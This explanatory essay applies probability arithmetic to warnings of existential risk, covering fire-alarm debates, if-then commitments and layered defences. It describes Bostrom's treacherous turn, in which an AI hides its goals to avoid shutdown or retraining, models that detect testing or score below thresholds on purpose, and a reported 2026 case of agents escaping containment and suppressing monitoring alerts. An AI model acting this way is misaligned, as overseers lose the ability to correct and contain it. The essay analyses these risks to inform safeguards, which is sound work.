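Three-quarters of the warnings in this example are false, yet each one should more than double people's estimate of the danger. That can easily change a decision, since the irreversible deployment that was worth 0 on average at a 10% risk would be worth −16.5 at 25%. The likelihood ratio cannot be calculated from Hansen and Tickner's count of false alarms, because the share of alarms that prove false also depends on how many technologies were dangerous to begin with.

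A second warning of the same strength would raise the estimate to 50%, and a third to 75%, but only if the warnings were independent; ten reports of one accident count as one warning. Years without a warning are evidence of lower risk only if somebody would have noticed a problem. If nobody measures how much influence people have over the economy, there will be no alarming measurements whether or not that influence is shrinking, so the estimate should stay at 10%.

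Some evidence about existential risk does not concern any particular technology. Bostrom argued in 2002 that finding traces of life that had evolved independently on another planet would be bad news, especially if the life was complex. Astronomers have seen no sign of civilisations spreading through space, so at least one step between a lifeless planet and such a civilisation must be extremely improbable. If complex life had evolved twice in one small region, the improbable step would be more likely to lie ahead of humanity.

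### When good behaviour is no evidence of safety

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described a case in which reassuring evidence is worthless. Suppose an AI system has goals that its developers would reject, and it understands that they would retrain it or shut it down if they found out. Its best plan is to cooperate until it is too strong for anyone to stop, when it can act on its real goals. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn.

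A trustworthy system would also cooperate at the early stage, so good behaviour is equally likely whether the system is dangerous or safe, and the likelihood ratio is 1. Developers who first estimated a 10% chance of danger should still estimate 10% after five years of perfect conduct.

Real systems may be worse at hiding their goals. Suppose a dangerous system has a 2% chance of revealing its goals during testing, and a safe one has a 0.1% chance of doing something that looks just as bad. Good behaviour then lowers a 10% estimate that the system is dangerous only to 9.8%, but a single lapse raises it to 69%. Developers who saw a lapse would be making a serious mistake if they simply trained the system until the lapses stopped, because a system that had become safe would then look the same as one that had learned to hide its goals.

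More testing may lower an estimate of risk only slightly, because a dangerous system that can fool one test can probably fool the next. Suppose the estimated chance that a system is dangerous is 10%, a safe system passes every test, and a dangerous one has a 95% chance of passing each. If the results were independent, passing 100 tests would reduce the estimate to less than 0.1%. If every dangerous system that passed the first test also passed the other 99, the estimate would fall only to about 9.5%.

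The treacherous turn requires a system that understands its situation and can keep up the deception. Less capable systems might try it and fail, which would warn people while they could still act on it. It is unclear how long that stage will last, since Bengio and colleagues reported that more models can already detect when developers are testing them.

### Whether people will agree that an alarm has sounded

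Evidence can justify action without convincing enough people to act together. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no event before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, would bring about widespread agreement to act.

Yudkowsky began with Latané and Darley's experiment, in which students stayed in a smoky room because nobody else seemed worried. He pointed out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door, since most alarms are false. In his view, an alarm gets people to leave because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for going.

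He expected advanced AI to produce only smoke, which people can always explain away. When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, it showed progress in AI, but it also showed that chess was easier to automate than many had assumed. Anyone who thought AGI was far off could conclude that the win was nearly as probable if AGI was far off as if it was near, which makes the likelihood ratio close to 1. The explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* notes that AI has since passed other proposed milestones, including Go, art and driving, without wide agreement that AGI was imminent.

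Yudkowsky also gave examples of experts who misjudged how close a technology was. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. At a conference, most members of a panel of prominent AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers.

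These examples are good evidence that experts struggle to predict when a breakthrough will come, but weaker evidence about whether people can recognise a danger. Experts could agree that AGI was close and still disagree about whether it would do harm, or they could recognise harm from systems that fell well short of AGI.

Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, replied that even real fire alarms rarely work as Yudkowsky described. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with unconcerned actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. Ten people died in a fire at a Woolworths shop in 1979. All of them were in the restaurant, where some customers had apparently wanted to finish their meals. Grace was unsure how well the evidence supported that explanation of the deaths.

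Grace doubted that people were waiting for an alarm or needed one. Evidence usually accumulates while discussion grows, and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking up early, which makes it easier for others to follow. She accepted that the fear of looking foolish slows this process, and that the process might not be good enough for AI. She thought people should try to reduce the social pressure because it delays a response, even though it doesn't prevent one.

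The disagreement between Grace and Yudkowsky matters less if the danger develops quickly. Suppose Grace is right that people are gradually persuaded, but this takes eight years and they have only five in which to act. They would be too late even though no one was paralysed, and Yudkowsky's advice to start work before there is agreement would still be sound. If they had thirty years, gradual persuasion could be enough.

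### The warning of July 2026

When OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company called it a "warning shot" for the world, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

People immediately disagreed about what the breach meant. Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026) quoted Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who called for mandatory independent safety testing and international cooperation to prevent "absolute disaster". The security engineer Matt Suiche said that people could already carry out such breaches with technology available well outside the leading laboratories. His remark could make the incident seem more worrying, because many people have that technology, or less informative, because experts should have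 expected something like it.

The incident is strong evidence that a leading developer could not reliably contain its own agents, but less clear evidence that AI development is heading for existential catastrophe. OpenAI said that the agents had been trying to complete their evaluations, and capable agents with weak safeguards might well behave this way even in a world where people eventually learned to control AI. Two people who accept every fact in OpenAI's report could therefore revise their estimates of existential risk by very different amounts. Someone who put the probability of such an incident at 90% if the course was catastrophic and 60% if it was not would raise an estimate of 10% to about 14%. Someone who put those probabilities at 60% and 6% would raise the same estimate to about 53%.

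The incident provides even less evidence about the gradual loss of influence that worries Kulveit and colleagues, because that loss could happen with every agent following its instructions.

Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that an internal OpenAI team saw agents break the rules of their test environment about two months before the breach. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI later wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

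Those signals look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. The staff on call may have dealt with many alerts that turned out not to matter, and nobody outside the company knows how many. But the tool worked, and the failure came afterwards, when people had to decide what the alert meant and whether it justified interrupting the work.

### Which responses the incident prompted

Listing the safety measures that came after the warning doesn't show whether people heeded it, because some might have happened anyway.

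OpenAI's own measures are the most clearly connected to the incident. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, OpenAI announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of its models' reasoning. It cited both the incident and the capabilities of its forthcoming model, Astra. It also slowed some training, for the same two reasons according to Le360's *OpenAI tightens AI safety controls after agents escape security test* (2026). The incident therefore contributed to these decisions, but OpenAI might have made some of them without it.

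In another direct response, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was entirely foreseeable because the company had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

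California's lawsuit against OpenAI could make other developers more careful but also less open. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint relies partly on OpenAI's statement that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A company that expects its reports to appear in a lawsuit has a reason to look less hard for losses of control. Courts and regulators can counter this by punishing concealment more severely than honest reporting.

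Other states had already begun to act. Sabin reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August in an investigation of the incident, and that attorneys general elsewhere asked the company to preserve internal documents. Congressman Casar's call for mandatory testing was also a direct reaction, but it did not itself create a legal requirement.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would start the first stage of training its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no specific incident or concern prompted the delay, so it was not a response to the incident if Amodei's account is right. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few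 months apart.

That makes six weeks a large part of one company's lead, but AI as a whole might be delayed by less. If a rival was going to reach a dangerous capability one week after Anthropic, the delay would postpone that capability by only a week. The delay may do more good through the security work Anthropic completes in the meantime.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical essay, points out that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay, since the company chose the original date and will decide when its safety work is good enough. The essay still accepts that Anthropic moved the date, because the company had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing for investors, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

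OpenAI responded to the July incident within weeks, and California within four months. Most of the measures clearly connected to it are meant to stop agents from escaping again. It is much harder to show that the warning changed the speed or direction of AI development as a whole.

### From a warning to a lower risk

A warning reduces existential risk only if people notice it in time, act on it and succeed in reversing course. Let h be the probability that the course will end in catastrophe if nobody corrects it. Let d be the chance that people detect the danger in time, a the chance that they act once they have detected it, and r the chance that their action works. Then

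**risk = h × (1 − d × a × r)**

Suppose h is 10%, d is 0.6, and a and r are both 0.5. The chance that all three steps succeed is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the risk falls from 10% to only 8.5%.

For the 1,000 technologies, this means that 60 of the 100 harmful ones produce a warning, people act on 30 of those warnings, and they prevent 15 catastrophes. The other 85 harmful technologies end in catastrophe. If people also act on half of the 180 false alarms, they intervene needlessly 90 times, or six times for every catastrophe they prevent. That could be very worthwhile if an intervention means a few months' delay, but much less so if it means permanently giving up a valuable technology.

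Better detection alone reduces the total risk only slightly. If d rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the risk falls from 8.5% to 7.75%. Even perfect detection would leave it at 7.5%, because people would still fail to act half the time, and half their actions would fail. Raising either a or r to 0.9 while d stays at 0.6 would reduce the risk to 7.3%. If all three were 0.9, it would be 2.7%.

Prevention reduces h directly. With the original values of d, a and r, lowering h from 10% to about 8.8% would achieve as much as perfect detection. A developer could do this by choosing a safer design, for example, which wouldn't require anyone to recognise a warning.

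### Links and layers

The correction fails if any one of the three steps fails. By contrast, *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence, any one of which can stop a threat before it kills everyone.

Prevention keeps the catastrophe from starting. Response keeps it from growing into a global catastrophe, and resilience allows some people to survive and recover even if it does. If c, g and e are the chances that a threat gets past each layer, the probability of extinction is

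**p = c × g × e**

If each of the three layers stops half of the threats that reach it, one threat in eight gets through. A correction likewise succeeds one time in eight if each of its three links works half the time. Adding independent layers makes people safer, but every extra step that a correction requires makes it less likely to work.

Detection, action and reversal mostly belong to the response layer, since together they determine how often people stop a threat that has already begun. Resilience would reduce the risk further. In the earlier example, if half of the catastrophes that nobody stopped left survivors who could rebuild, the risk would fall from 8.5% to 4.25%.

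Resilience of this kind would help against only some existential catastrophes. Isolated islands and underground shelters might save people from a pandemic, but they would not restore human influence over an economy run by AI. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues limit their analysis to extinction.

They advise comparing how many times one could halve the chance of a threat getting through each of the three layers, because halving it at any layer halves the total risk. Stopping a large asteroid from causing global damage once it has hit may be nearly impossible, so money is better spent on deflecting it beforehand or on securing food supplies. When every layer has a decent chance of stopping the threat and the budget is large, they recommend spending on all three, because the cheapest improvements to any one layer soon run out.

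For threats that grow step by step, they recommend detecting damage early and responding quickly, which organisations can do by keeping plans and trained people ready. The threat must also not be able to disable the response, so an organisation should not store its plan for a power cut only on a computer. A similar precaution applies to AI agents, because detection and containment may fail together if the agents can suppress the alerts used to monitor them. Associated Press reports that, according to Bonta, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to do this.

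### Correlated steps and uncertain numbers

The formula can be misleading when people use averages in it. In the example, d, a and r average 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 across all harmful courses. Suppose half of those courses are slow and obvious, with all three values at 0.9, and the other half are fast and hidden, with values of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The averages are the same, but people now correct about 37% of harmful courses instead of 15%, and the risk is 6.3%. Nearly four-fifths of the remaining risk comes from the fast and hidden half, where people could learn little about their chances from ordinary successes.

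The Collingridge dilemma produces the opposite error. Suppose half of the harmful courses become obvious only after the technology is entrenched, so d is 0.9 and r is 0.1. The other half are easy to reverse but hard to spot, so d is 0.3 and r is 0.9. With a at 0.5 throughout, the averages are again the same, but the risk is 9.1%. To avoid both errors, people have to estimate each step for the cases that reach it. For example, r should be how often reversal works among the dangers that people have noticed and acted on.

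All these inputs are judgements. Nobody can count past existential catastrophes to find out how often they happen, so Bostrom defined the probability of such a risk as the best current subjective estimate. He gave the first atomic bomb test as an example. Some people had feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not, but he held that the test was an existential risk given what people knew then.

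Such estimates can be biased. Bostrom suggested that people may find a scenario more plausible if it would make a good film, so they might overrate a struggle against invaders and underrate an extinction that comes without warning. A slow decline with no villain would presumably be underrated too.

With d, a and r at their original values, people remove 15% of the risk whether h is 1% or 30%. They can therefore see which step most needs improvement without knowing how dangerous the technology is. But they need a rough value of h to decide how much money or growth to give up for that improvement.

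The formula also treats h as fixed, but people may take more risks when they trust their ability to recover. Suppose better methods of reversal raise r from 0.5 to 0.9, which lowers the risk from 8.5% to 7.3%. If developers then feel safe enough to build more dangerous systems, and h rises from 10% to 12%, the risk becomes about 8.8%, slightly higher than before the improvement. The improvement reduces the risk only if h stays below about 11.6%.

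OpenAI has argued for relying on society's ability to recover. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compared AI safeguards to the roads, seat belts and traffic laws that made cars safer without stopping people from driving, according to the Los Angeles Times. The comparison is reasonable for frequent, local harms but a poor guide to a catastrophe that could happen only once.

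### Deciding in advance what will count

If people will always disagree about whether early signs indicate danger, they can agree beforehand on what they will treat as a warning. Some AI companies have made "if-then commitments", promising particular safeguards if a model reaches a particular level of capability. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that can give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon until safeguards reliably block such requests.

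A threshold agreed in advance does some of what Yudkowsky wanted from a fire alarm. People agree what a sign would mean before anyone has money or pride at stake, and those who later call for a halt can point to that agreement. Grace thought that literal alarms might help in a similar way, because someone who responds to one can defend the decision without relying on a personal judgement that others might ridicule. A written threshold also stays the same when people's idea of what is normal changes.

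This could have helped with the June alert at OpenAI. The staff on call had to decide whether the activity was serious enough to interrupt an evaluation. They would not have had to make that decision under a rule that any unauthorised activity of a certain kind stops the evaluation until someone has explained it. They would have lost some time whenever the activity turned out to be harmless, but a paused evaluation is easy to restart.

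Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, accepts that companies' early commitments are often vague and poorly justified. He argues that fully researched standards could easily take decades, so companies should try rough versions, notice their faults and keep revising them, much as they develop their products. He would judge companies by how often they revise their commitments and whether they resolve the questions they have left open.

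Revision also creates a loophole. A company about to cross a threshold may sincerely conclude that the threshold was too strict, and this conclusion would also save it a great deal of money. Outside enforcement would make the loophole harder to use. Amodei's November essay called for blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. But a legal threshold that measured the wrong thing would take longer to correct. One compromise is to let companies change a threshold only for future models, so that nobody can relax it for a model that is about to cross it.

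The level of the threshold also matters. Suppose people set it lower in the original example, so that the alarm catches 90% of harmful courses instead of 60%, but also goes off for half of the safe ones. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.8, and an alarm now raises the estimate only to about 17%. If people still act on half of the alarms, they prevent 22.5 catastrophes per 1,000 technologies instead of 15, but they intervene needlessly 225 times instead of 90. The frequent false alarms may also make people less likely to act. If they act on only a third of the alarms, they prevent 15 catastrophes, the same number as with the higher threshold.

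Low thresholds therefore suit small, temporary responses, such as stopping a test or calling in an outside reviewer. A permanent ban needs stronger evidence, unless waiting for that evidence would mean passing the point of no return. People can also use two thresholds, an early one that triggers closer monitoring and a later one that halts deployment.

Thresholds don't help against a danger that nobody has thought to measure, or against a system that can deliberately score below the limit. People who use them still need to watch for the unexpected and investigate incidents like the one in July. But waiting for an undeniable alarm works only if the danger becomes obvious, and others agree that it has, while there is still time to act. Agreeing on a threshold in advance at least removes part of the delay between seeing a warning and deciding how to respond.
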